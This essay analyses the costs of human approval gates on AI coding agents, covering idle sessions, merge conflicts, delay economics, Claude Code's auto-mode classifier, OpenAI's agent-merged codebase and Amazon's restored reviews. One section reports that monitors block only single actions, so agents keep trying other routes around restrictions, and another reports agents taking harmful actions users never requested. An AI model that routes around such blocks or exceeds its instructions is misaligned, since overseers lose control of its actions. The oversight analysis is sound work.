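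For people on subscriptions, the constraint may be a usage limit. Ward describes reaching the limit and having to either wait for it to reset or pay to continue. Running several busy sessions uses up the allowance sooner, while idle sessions don't draw on it. Subscribers who regularly reach the limit would therefore reach it sooner if approvals were faster, without getting much more output.

Idle sessions are a bigger problem when they tie up equipment, and agents don't always wait for a person. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. Another Claude session approved the plans and AI reviewers checked the code, so the process did not wait for human approval, but the model was still working only 26% of the time. The rest of the time included tests,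 builds, checks in a phone simulator and waits for the next message.

At that rate, switching between about four features would have kept the model busy, but the run used a single simulator, and the features would probably have queued for it. After a few changes, Blahunka built twice as many features in the next run. This was one person's project, but it suggests that a company's agents could still be idle for much of the day even if it removed human approval.

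### What Anthropic's 80% figure measures

Sessions at Anthropic are idle for a similar share of the time, in their case because they are waiting for people. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure of around 80% from Wilmers and colleagues. The body of Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) article, *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, explains that this is the share of elapsed time that Claude sessions spend waiting for human input. The article's summary line describes it as 80% of session delays, a different claim that could be true even if sessions seldom waited.

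It covers interactive sessions, which employees direct themselves. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, says the agents wait for people to give instructions, confirm results or set the next direction. Only some of that waiting is for approval. Removing an approval gate would not shorten the wait for an agent that has finished its work and needs a new assignment.

Long waits may also distort the 80% figure. The study's separate count of agent working hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of its methods. If the 80% includes these longer waits, sessions that employees left open overnight could account for much of it. Otherwise, the idle time consists of many short waits, as one would expect when a person moves between sessions all day.

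Suppose each task takes 15 minutes of agent work and then 15 minutes of a developer's attention, and the developer goes from one open session to the next. A session can then be idle 80% of the time without reducing output.

| Sessions open | Share of time each session waits for the developer | Tasks finished per hour | Developer busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
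| 5 | 80% | 4 | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 4 | 100% |

With five sessions open, each one waits 80% of the time. Closing three would cut this idle share to 50%, and opening five more would raise it to 90%, but the developer would still finish four tasks an hour in either case. Beyond two sessions, the idle share depends on how many are open and doesn't measure how much work gets done.

Pistillo and colleagues still have a point about the potential gain. If the five sessions needed no attention, they could finish 20 tasks an hour instead of four. But the developer in this example can't achieve that gain by answering sooner, because every minute is already taken. Halving the attention each task needs would double the output. A developer with one session who takes an hour to answer each time could produce the same 80%, and in that case prompt replies would help a great deal.

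Other results from the study suggest that Anthropic's employees are closer to the busy developer. By August 2026, interactive agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked, so the idle sessions had not kept the company from running a great deal of work in parallel. (The count adds up subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts, and may include waits shorter than 30 minutes.)

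The study also estimated how long it would take to read everything the agents wrote, assuming a speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly figures as 12 hours per person in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of it is probably intermediate work, but faster response times would not create enough time to read the rest. Hochstein also notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

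### The cost of moving between agents

A processor can switch threads within a few cycles. A person switching between agents needs longer, because they first have to choose an agent and recall what it was doing, as the robot operators that Olsen and Wood studied had to do with robots.

Choosing among requests is harder when they all look equally important. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding. According to Hochstein, the agents can't judge when an interruption is justified because they lack a good model of what the engineer is doing. The engineer has to look at a request to find out whether it could have waited.

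Suppose that recalling the context adds 5 minutes to each 15-minute review. The labor cost rises from $25 to $33.33, and a reviewer's maximum falls from 32 changes a day to 24. This is still cheaper than having a developer watch one agent, which takes 45 minutes of paid time per change. If the developer would otherwise just watch, moving between agents saves time unless each switch adds more than half an hour. The case for switching is weaker for a developer who has other work to do, because they would not have wasted the wait.

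The share of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions that went to "meta-work", such as monitoring agents or planning their tasks, rose from 10% to 22% between fall 2025 and spring 2026. In infrastructure teams it was 29%. One employee built an agent to triage requests from other agents. The percentages come from an automated classification of 2,000 chat summaries. They measure sessions rather than hours, but they suggest that supervising many agents adds work beyond reading what they produce.

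Agents that need less guidance reduce the number of switches per task. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that over six months in 2025, Claude Code went from about 10 actions to about 20 before needing human input. The summary of the same study reports that human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. But people also start more tasks. Code commits by Anthropic's engineers later rose fivefold in six months. Even if turns per commit had fallen by a third over that period, engineers would have had more than three times as many turns to take.

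Asynchronous work does let reviewers decide when to switch tasks. Suppose a developer loses 10 minutes every time they return to their own work after a review. If they review sixteen changes a day as each arrives, they lose 160 minutes, on top of four hours of reading. If they review them in two sittings of eight, they lose only 20 minutes. Some changes then wait more than four hours, but an agent with about ten independent tasks in rotation stays busy, so reviewing in batches saves the company more than two hours of labor a day.

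## Costs of delayed approval that remain when agents work asynchronously

An agent with enough independent tasks can work through a four-hour wait for approval without losing any output. The change under review still takes effect four hours late, which holds up the people and tasks that depend on that change. The delay can also create extra work, some of it for the reviewer.

### Steps that depend on one another

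The chain of ten half-hour steps, each needing the approved result of the one before, takes 45 hours with the gate and 5 hours without it. Reviewing the steps takes 2.5 hours and costs $250, whether it happens at the gate or afterwards, so the gate adds 40 hours of delay but no reviewer time. If reviewers answer only during an eight-hour day, 45 hours is more than a working week.

Extra agents can't shorten the chain, because the second step has nothing to build on until somebody approves the first. The chain is the project's critical path. Suppose the same project also contains 72 half-hour tasks that depend on nothing. One agent can do all of them while the steps of the chain wait for review. If each verdict on the chain still takes four hours, the project takes this long:

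| Agents | All 82 tasks without the gate | All 82 tasks with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 h | 45 h |
| 2 | 20.5 h | 45 h |
| 10 | 5 h | 45 h |

With one agent, the approval gate makes the project only 10% longer because parallel work offsets nearly all of the delay, but with ten agents it makes the project nine times as long. If a company keeps buying agents, the length of its projects will eventually depend almost entirely on how quickly people answer approval requests.

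Unlike a list of unrelated bug fixes, a new feature often involves a chain of dependent tasks, because the screens depend on the server code, which depends on the database.

### Code that changes while work waits

A finished change can go out of date while it waits for approval. The agent wrote it against a copy of the shared code, and other people and agents keep merging changes into the original. If one of those changes edits the same lines, Git, the tool that merges them, can't combine the two versions automatically and reports a merge conflict. Someone then has to repair the waiting change, and a reviewer may have to read it again.

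Suppose three other changes merge every hour, and each has a 2% chance of touching the same lines as a change awaiting approval. The chance of a conflict after h hours is 1 − 0.98^(3h), which is 6% after one hour, 22% after four hours and 56% after 13.5 hours. If the company triples its number of agents to fill the waiting time, nine changes merge every hour and the four-hour figure rises to 52%. More parallel work therefore makes waiting changes go out of date sooner. If every conflict leads to another full reading, a 22% chance of conflict adds about $5 to the $25 that an average change costs to review.

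Conflicts are common, at least among pull requests that nobody has merged. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests and found conflicts in 27.67% of them. The rate was about 10% for the smallest changes (a median of 2 lines) and 32% to 33% for medium-sized ones. The sample contains only pull requests that were still open or had closed without merging, because Git does not record conflicts that somebody resolved before a merge. Unmerged pull requests made up 142,652 of the 932,791 in the original dataset. If none of the others ever had a conflict, the rate for the whole dataset would be about 4%, so the true rate is probably between 4% and 28%.

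Agents' changes also conflict with one another. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests were open at the same time as another one in the same repository. They then tried to merge pairs of these overlapping pull requests, one for each repository and type of pair. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. These tests detect only conflicts in the text. Two changes can merge cleanly and still break the program, for instance if one adds a required input to a function and the other calls the function the old way.

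Neither study relates these conflicts to the time a change spent in the queue, so it is hard to tell how many result from waiting. Ogenrwot and Businge tested open pull requests against the current code, so a change abandoned months earlier could count as a conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 79 pairs of changes that conflicted although their own edits did not overlap. It could not determine whether either change would already have conflicted with the main code, because the data did not include the state of that code at the time for every pair.

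Some changes never get merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected agent pull requests and found that 38% had closed without meaningful human involvement and 23% duplicated other work. One maintainer wrote, "Too old already superseded by more recent pushes." In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 12% of 92 rejected pull requests lost out to another solution and 3.3% had become obsolete, while only one failed because of merge conflicts. Changes may therefore be replaced by newer work more often than they are blocked by merge conflicts, though 64.1% of those 92 rejections came with no explanation.

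Inactivity also doesn't always mean that reviewers ran out of time. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that 30 unmerged bug fixes (9.2%) closed automatically after a period of inactivity, but 27 of the 30 came from a single coding product, which may close inactive pull requests sooner than others do. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes a pull request that closed after the coding agent Devin posted a comment citing inactivity. Other closures follow a project's own rules. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) describes a bot that labels a pull request as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later. A wait of four hours or even two days is far shorter than that limit.

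### Expired caches and forgotten tasks

Before a model continues a long session, it has to process the whole conversation so far. AI companies keep the result of that processing in a cache for a limited time and charge much less for a request that can reuse it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of 5 minutes, with a one-hour option at a higher price. With Claude Fable 5.2, reading a million tokens from the cache costs $0.20, and writing them again after the cache has expired costs $10. The lifetime is counted from the start of a request, so a response that takes four minutes leaves about one minute to send the next request.

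OpenAI keeps the cache for at least 30 minutes on its newer models. Developers can extend this to 12 hours by paying 2.5 times the normal input price to store the conversation, instead of 1.25 times. A 12-hour cache would last through a four-hour wait for review, but it would expire overnight if a change were submitted at 6 p.m. and reviewed at 9 a.m. the next day.

Suppose an agent's session has grown to 200,000 tokens when the reviewer asks for revisions. With Fable 5.2, resuming costs $0.04 within five minutes, while the session is still cached, and $2.00 after four hours. Letting the cache expire is cheaper than sending a small request every four minutes to keep the session cached, which would cost about $2.40. The company pays to resume only if the reviewer sends the work back, which happened in 5.6% to 11.2% of reviews in Yu and colleagues' data, so the average cost is at most about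 22 cents per change.

The text of the conversation survives when a cache expires, but a company can lose more when the sandbox, the temporary computer on which the agent works, shuts down. Running programs stop, and files the agent has not saved elsewhere may disappear. Login credentials may also expire, since security teams often keep their lifetimes short to limit the damage if someone steals them. An agent that resumes the next morning may then have to wait again for a person to sign back in.

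People also lose track of what they were doing. If a developer needs ten minutes to remember what they asked for and why, that costs about $17 in working time, roughly eight times as much as rebuilding the cache. Developers lose this time whenever they have to act on a late verdict, whether or not the agent needs to resume.

### Building on work that nobody has approved

An agent can avoid the waits in a chain by building the second step on its own unapproved version of the first. The risk is that the reviewer rejects the first step and the agent has to discard everything it built on it. For each step submitted:

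expected steps discarded = r × m

Here r is the probability of rejection and m is the number of later steps the agent completes before the verdict. In the example, the agent completes eight half-hour steps during a four-hour wait. With a 10% chance of rejection, it discards an average of 0.8 steps for each one it submits. That is 24 minutes of agent work, worth about $3 at Herbold's price of $3.80 per change.

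The average is lower for the ten-step chain because the last few steps have less work built on them. The table assumes that a rejection discards all later work and that the next attempt is just as likely to fail.

| Chance of rejection per step | Agent waits for each verdict | Agent keeps going | Later steps discarded, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 h | 9 h | 0 |
| 10% | 50 h | 14 h | 4.9 |
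| 30% | 64 h | 28 h | 19 |
| 50% | 90 h | 54 h | 44 |

Continuing saves 36 hours in every row because the agent overlaps nine of the ten original waits with work or with one another. A rejection adds 4.5 hours under either policy, since the agent has to redo the step and get another verdict. At a 30% rejection rate, the discarded steps cost about $72, or $2 for each hour saved. A reviewer who reads the steps in order need not spend time on the discarded ones.

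Real rejection rates are probably within the table's range. Ehsani and colleagues studied 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 71.48% were merged and 28.5% were rejected or not yet accepted. Many rejections have nothing to do with the quality of the work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found an identifiable failure by the agent in only 35.7%, while the reason for another 33.1% was unclear. These figures suggest that reviewers reject between 10% and 20% of agents' pull requests because of a fault. The estimate is rough because the samples differ and some of the merged changes had little or no review.

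A rejection need not invalidate all later work. *RepoMAS* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that keeps a graph of task dependencies. When the system accepts a patch, it reruns the tasks that the patch affects and everything downstream of them. It reuses other results only if their inputs, requirements and responsible agents have not changed. With records like these, an agent would have to discard at most r × m.

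The calculation applies only to work that the agent can throw away, such as eight unmerged code changes. A company can't easily take back eight payments to suppliers. A reviewer who finds a fault in the first step may also be reluctant to reject it if the agent has already built eight more steps on it, which would make the review less strict than it appears.

### Mistakes repeated before the first verdict

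Suppose four agents share instructions that specify the wrong date format. Each finishes a change every 30 minutes and moves on to the next. If the first verdict arrives 4.5 hours after they start, they have already submitted 36 changes with the same mistake. If a reviewer had started on the first change as soon as it was submitted, the verdict would have arrived 45 minutes after the agents started, with only four changes finished and four more half done.

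When agents share instructions that contain a mistake, they all repeat it, even if their tasks are independent. The number of faulty changes is the number of agents, times the changes each one makes per hour, times the hours until the reviewer's first verdict. Doubling the number of agents therefore doubles the faulty work produced during the same delay.

Redoing 36 changes costs about $137 in agent work. That is most of the total cost if the reviewer recognizes the problem in the first change and sends the others back unread. If no one notices the mistake until all 36 have been read, reading the corrected versions costs another $900. PMI's *Why Looking at Delays in the Value Stream Is So Important* makes the same point about product development in general: delayed feedback adds work as well as postponing the result.

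Direct measurements of repeated mistakes are hard to find. Two related findings are the duplicates in Ehsani and colleagues' sample and the conflicts in which two agents each wrote their own version of the same new file (15.1% of the conflicts Xu and colleagues found). But faster review would not prevent duplicates when two agents start the same task at the same moment. Some duplicates may also be deliberate, since a developer can give one task to several agents and keep the best result.

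### Postponed value

A useful change does no good while it sits in the queue, even if nothing goes wrong. Reinertsen, the product-development consultant, calls the resulting loss the cost of delay, which O'Reilly's *Cost of Delay* defines as the income a company loses if a project is one month late. According to the Scrum.org article *Price Your Time* (2026), Reinertsen estimated in a 2009 book that roughly 85% of product managers do not know this figure for their projects.

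Suppose a change will save the company $7,300 a month, or about $10 an hour. A four-hour wait then costs $40, more than the $25 the company pays for the review. Correcting a help page is probably worth far less than $7,300 a month, while fixing a checkout page that turns customers away could be worth that much in an hour.

The agent's other work does not reduce this cost. If it submits sixteen such changes a day and each one waits four hours, the company loses $640 a day. That is only about half a percent of the first month's savings from those changes. With the delay included, dropping review would save $65 per change instead of $25. One extra major bug in every 385 changes would then cancel out the gain, compared with one in a thousand when the delay is left out.

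A busy reviewer can also use the cost of delay to decide what to review first. Reinertsen recommends dividing the cost of delay by the time the job takes and starting with the highest result. Suppose one waiting change loses $60 an hour and takes two hours to review, while another loses $40 an hour and takes half an hour. The results are 30 and 80, so the second change should go first. The total loss is then $170, compared with $220 in the other order. Both orders take 2.5 hours of review, so the $50 saving requires no extra labor.

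### Warnings that wait for a person

When a warning is waiting for a person, delay is a reason to review more, whereas in the cases so far it might tempt a company to review less. AI companies use automated monitors to flag suspicious behavior by their agents, and a person then looks at the flag and decides how to respond. The agent usually keeps working in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors able to block an agent generally block only individual actions, so the agent can keep trying other ways around the restriction.

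The delay between an agent's action and the remedy has three parts: from the action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the company's monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

The total delay was as much as 2 hours 48 minutes. The wait for a reviewer made up about 2% of it, so a shorter queue could have saved only about three minutes. The time from review to remedy made up 89%, during which an agent that finishes a task every half hour could have completed about five more. A company that records only the wait for a reviewer would miss nearly all of this delay.

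Other warnings wait much longer for a reviewer. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity, or within a few days early in a model's deployment. A sudden surge in warnings could lengthen the wait. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 warnings at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, so clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. They accept that a company could speed up in an emergency but doubt that this would be enough.

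This harm is a reason to speed up human review rather than drop it, since without review the harm would continue unless something else stopped the agent. Faster review requires reviewers to have more spare time. If flags arrive at random and take an average of 15 minutes to review, the queueing formula shows that a single reviewer must be free about 83% of the time to keep the average wait down to three minutes. Each review then costs $150 in wages instead of $25. Somebody also needs the authority and the technical means to stop the agent, or the remedy will still be slow.

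### How widely each cost applies

Postponed value affects the most work, because almost any change worth making is worth having sooner, but the loss is small for most changes. Staleness is the next most widespread. It can affect any work on shared code, and it gets worse as more agents merge changes into the same repository. Repeated mistakes are a risk wherever agents share instructions, as they do in much parallel work, but they become a serious problem only when the instructions are wrong and nobody notices quickly. Forgetting affects developers who have to act on a late verdict. An expired cache matters only when the agent has to resume, and even then it costs very little.

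Dependent steps affect fewer projects but can cause much longer delays. In the example, the approval gate accounted for 40 of the 45 hours. Discarded work mainly affects companies that try to avoid those waits by letting agents continue without approval. Continuing harm occurs only with agents that can do damage before anyone stops them, and it is the only one of these problems that gets worse if a company removes the reviewer.

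Delay is therefore a weak reason for a company to drop its approval requirement when its agents mostly fix unrelated bugs. It is a much stronger reason when they build features step by step, particularly if the company has enough agents to finish all its other work while the next step waits for approval.

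## Which cost companies cite when they remove or restore approval

Several companies have publicly explained why they dropped or added an approval gate. Besides delay and reviewer hours, they often cite a third reason, which is that reviewers no longer catch much.

Both costs are harder to justify when review catches few faults. In the running example, a review costs $25 and holds up a change for 4 hours. If one change in ten has a fault and the reviewer notices half the faults, the company reviews 20 changes for each fault it catches, which takes $500 in wages and 80 hours of waiting. If the reviewer grows careless and notices only one fault in ten, each catch takes $2,500 in wages and 400 hours of waiting, even though each review is no slower or more expensive than before. A manager who complains that review finds nothing may therefore be objecting to the wages, the waiting or both.

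### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Each prompt covers one action and blocks the agent until the user responds, so one task can stop dozens of times.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check. Other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

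The check has two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the same action. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

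According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 14. Large business customers still had to switch it on at that point, and any user can go back to prompts. In October, the company said it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic gives all three reasons. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, cites delay, because users can't start a large task and walk away when there are so many prompts. The engineering article emphasizes fatigue, because people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. The August article adds that prompts burden users with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

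### Seconds to answer, hours to wait

How much time each prompt takes depends on where the user is. Suppose an agent works on a task for two hours and asks for permission every five minutes, 24 times in all, the last time just before it finishes. Each answer takes five seconds.

| What the developer does | Task finished after | Time spent answering | Time tied to the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and watches | 2 h 2 min | 2 min | 2 h 2 min |
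| Looks in every 30 minutes | 12 h | 2 min | 2 min |
| Looks in every 30 minutes, with prompts nine times rarer | 2 h 30 min | 10 s | 10 s |

The figure in the last row comes from *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

Answering all 24 prompts costs $3.33 in wages. Waiting for them is the larger burden. It adds ten hours to the task unless the developer stays to avoid the delay, which takes two hours of paid time worth about $200. The developer spends nearly all of those two hours waiting for the next prompt, and reading twice as fast would save one minute. Permission prompts therefore suggest that delay is the larger problem, although people can avoid it by staying with the agent.

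Most of the customers' stories fit this. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped for permission at 10:05 p.m. and Zhou had come back at 9 a.m., it would have waited almost 11 hours for an answer that takes five seconds to give. Zhou also runs three or four sessions at once and objects to having to "click approve all the time".

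Chad Kunsman, who works at the business-software company Gusto, runs sessions of about twenty minutes, so overnight waits aren't a factor. Kunsman still finds auto mode far faster than approval prompts. Each prompt is a small interruption for someone at the keyboard, and the objection is partly to the work of answering.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For those users, the automated check added some review where there had been almost none.

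### What people caught by clicking

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The high approval rate on its own is weak evidence of careless review, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

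The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their refusals to the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers take five seconds per command, reviewers working without the classifier would spend about ten hours, or $1,000, for each dangerous command they caught. If they reviewed commands after the classifier, they would spend about 240 hours, or $24,000, for each additional catch. That figure excludes the agent's waiting time and is close to the $25,000 Herbold assumes for a major bug.

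These figures probably make the prompts look worse than they are. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. Developers might read prompts more carefully when their own data is at risk. Clearly dangerous commands may also be easy for a classifier to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. The engineering article describes the change as "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

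Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the sessions, and people may choose manual approval because their work is riskier. Kunsman, for example, returns to checking each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

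### More pull requests for the next reviewer

Among business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because developers who already shipped more may have been the first to adopt it.

If auto mode caused the whole 25% increase in pull requests shipped, it cut the time spent on each one by 20%. If it did so by removing eight of every nine interruptions, and each interruption took the same amount of time, then interruptions had taken up roughly 22% of the time per pull request. In the 12-hour example, the share was 83%. Most users evidently did not leave their agents waiting that long, because they either stayed nearby or had other sessions running.

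The extra pull requests still need review. At Nuro and Adobe, engineers let agents work in auto mode and then check the finished pull requests. If a reviewer's load rose from 24 changes a day to 30, with 15 minutes per review, the queueing formula predicts that the average time to a verdict would rise from one hour to four. A company that removes permission prompts because of delay may therefore face delay again at pull request review, where reading takes minutes instead of seconds and reviewer hours matter much more.

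### OpenAI's project with no hand-written code

One team at OpenAI also made review of pull requests optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal software product in which agents wrote every line, including tests and documentation. Three engineers started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had grown to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests.

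An engineer describes a task, and an agent writes the change and checks it. Other agents then review the change, and the first agent revises it until they approve. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own.

Lopopolo calls "human time and attention" the team's one truly scarce resource. At Herbold's reading pace, a million lines would take between 5,000 and 7,500 hours to review. Three engineers working 40-hour weeks have about 2,600 hours in five months. Even if they had spent every working hour reading, they could have reviewed at most about half of the code, however short the waiting times were.

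But Lopopolo seems to cite delay when explaining why the team has so few blocking gates: "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo begins the same sentence by saying that the agents' throughput far exceeds human attention. There aren't enough people to review everything, so changes would have to wait, and the team refuses to accept that wait. This is close to the view that scarce reviewers cause both costs, although Lopopolo never puts it that way in the article.

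In a later interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says the scarce resource is now "synchronous human attention", meaning attention that somebody has to give at a particular moment. In a conference talk transcribed in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026), Lopopolo estimates a personal limit of about three sessions at once and says that running more requires removing that kind of attention from the process.

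An hour of synchronous attention is a greater burden than other hours of work because the person can't choose when to give it. Lopopolo says in the interview that most human review now happens after the merge, although the interview's title includes the phrase "0% human review". The team still does some of the reading, but agents no longer wait for it.

It is less clear whether this saved much labor. The team's three engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code left by agents, a total of 24 hours a week. At the project's average of about 69 pull requests a week, that is 21 minutes per pull request, more than the 15 minutes of reading in the running example. Lopopolo says this didn't scale, so the team wrote its standards into the repository and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. People can review most of those repairs in under a minute.

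### Why low throughput would change the answer

Lopopolo warns that so few gates would be "irresponsible" in a low-throughput environment. The article doesn't explain why, but reviewer hours and waiting time may be the reason. A team that merges one change a week can review it for $25, and no other changes compete for the reviewer's time. If a fault gets through, it may stay in place until the next release. A team that merges ten changes a day has much more to read, and an agent can add a fix within hours.

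Cheap corrections depend on more than speed, though. Dropping a review pays off if:

chance that review would catch a fault × cost of the fault < cost of reading + cost of delay

Reviewing the change described earlier costs $65, made up of $40 for the four-hour wait and $25 for reading. If review would catch a fault in one such change in ten, the company should keep the approval requirement whenever the average fault costs more than $650. A broken button in an internal tool may cost less than that. OpenAI's product had a few hundred users inside the company and some outside testers, so most faults probably affected people who could report them and wait for a fix. Fast repairs would help a company much less if it had sent money to the wrong account.

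The article gives no count of faults that reached users, and the team itself estimated that the work took a tenth of the usual time. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will stay over years. OpenAI sells the agent the team used, so it has an interest in a good result, as Anthropic does with auto mode.

### Amazon after its outages

Amazon, by contrast, restored some approval requirements, although exactly what it restored is disputed. In March 2026, its retail site had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage when shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, relays a Financial Times report that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

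Amazon says that it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The evidence for the senior sign-off rule is therefore the Financial Times's account of internal messages, and Amazon contradicts that account.

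The evidence is better for stricter review that isn't specific to AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, also relying on reports of internal documents, says the stricter review applies for 90 days to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers who change those systems need additional approvals and must document more.

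Amazon publicly confirms another approval step, which it added after an outage at its cloud business in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter as saying that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, reports that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Amazon says that a person's mistake in setting access controls caused the outage, that the effect was very limited, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" in response.

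### What made both costs worth paying

A second approval uses reviewer hours and delays the change, but Amazon does not put a price on either in its statements. It cites availability and mistakes with a "high blast radius", meaning that one error can affect a large part of the business.

According to Canadian Occupational Safety, Amazon's outage on March 5 led to 6.3 million lost orders, and one on March 2 led to 120,000. Assuming Amazon earns $1 on an average order, the larger outage cost $6.3 million. That would pay for 252,000 reviews at $25 each, or about eight per system per day across 335 systems for 90 days. If each review also causes $40 in delay, the same amount would cover about three per system per day.

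So preventing one such outage could justify reviewing every change to these systems for the whole period, provided that the reviewers would have caught the mistake. Some customers who couldn't check out probably came back later, so the estimate overstates the benefit of review. The calculation also works only because the stricter rules cover few systems. Reviewing changes to a tool that a few hundred employees use would cost as much and prevent much smaller losses.

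A second person might not have caught the mistake. A colleague might have known that the outdated wiki page the engineer trusted was wrong, but a senior engineer approving the fiftieth change of the day might have let it through. Amazon's security leadership seems to share that doubt. In an interview summarized in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first and a poor one soon afterwards.

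Brandwine's view is compatible with the peer review that Amazon added for production access, which brings in a second person at a point where a mistake is serious. The approvals that Brandwine criticizes are frequent and often go to the person who started the agent. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, but the December outage still happened. It isn't clear whether the engineer had left that default on.

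Brandwine also talks about balancing the risk of untested software against the risk of "falling behind". This resembles Gwern's competitive argument, though Brandwine's company was adding approvals in the same year.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Companies may have reasons that they prefer not to publish. It sounds better to say that reviewers miss most dangerous commands than that review slows down customers or costs too much. Amazon had reason to play down any connection between its outages and the AI tools it wanted engineers to use. Roytburg reports, citing the Financial Times, that an internal document for the March meeting at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake, and we can't tell which from the two versions alone.

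The reviews a company keeps are often better evidence of why it dropped the others than the reason it gives, because a company trying to reduce waiting time will keep different reviews from one trying to save reviewer hours.

| If the real problem was | The company would still be willing to keep |
|---|---|
| Delay | Review that someone can do at once, and reading after the work takes effect |
| Reviewer hours | Review that takes a minute, even if the work waits overnight for it |
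| Reviewers who catch too little | Review in which people do find faults, as long as the faults are worth finding |

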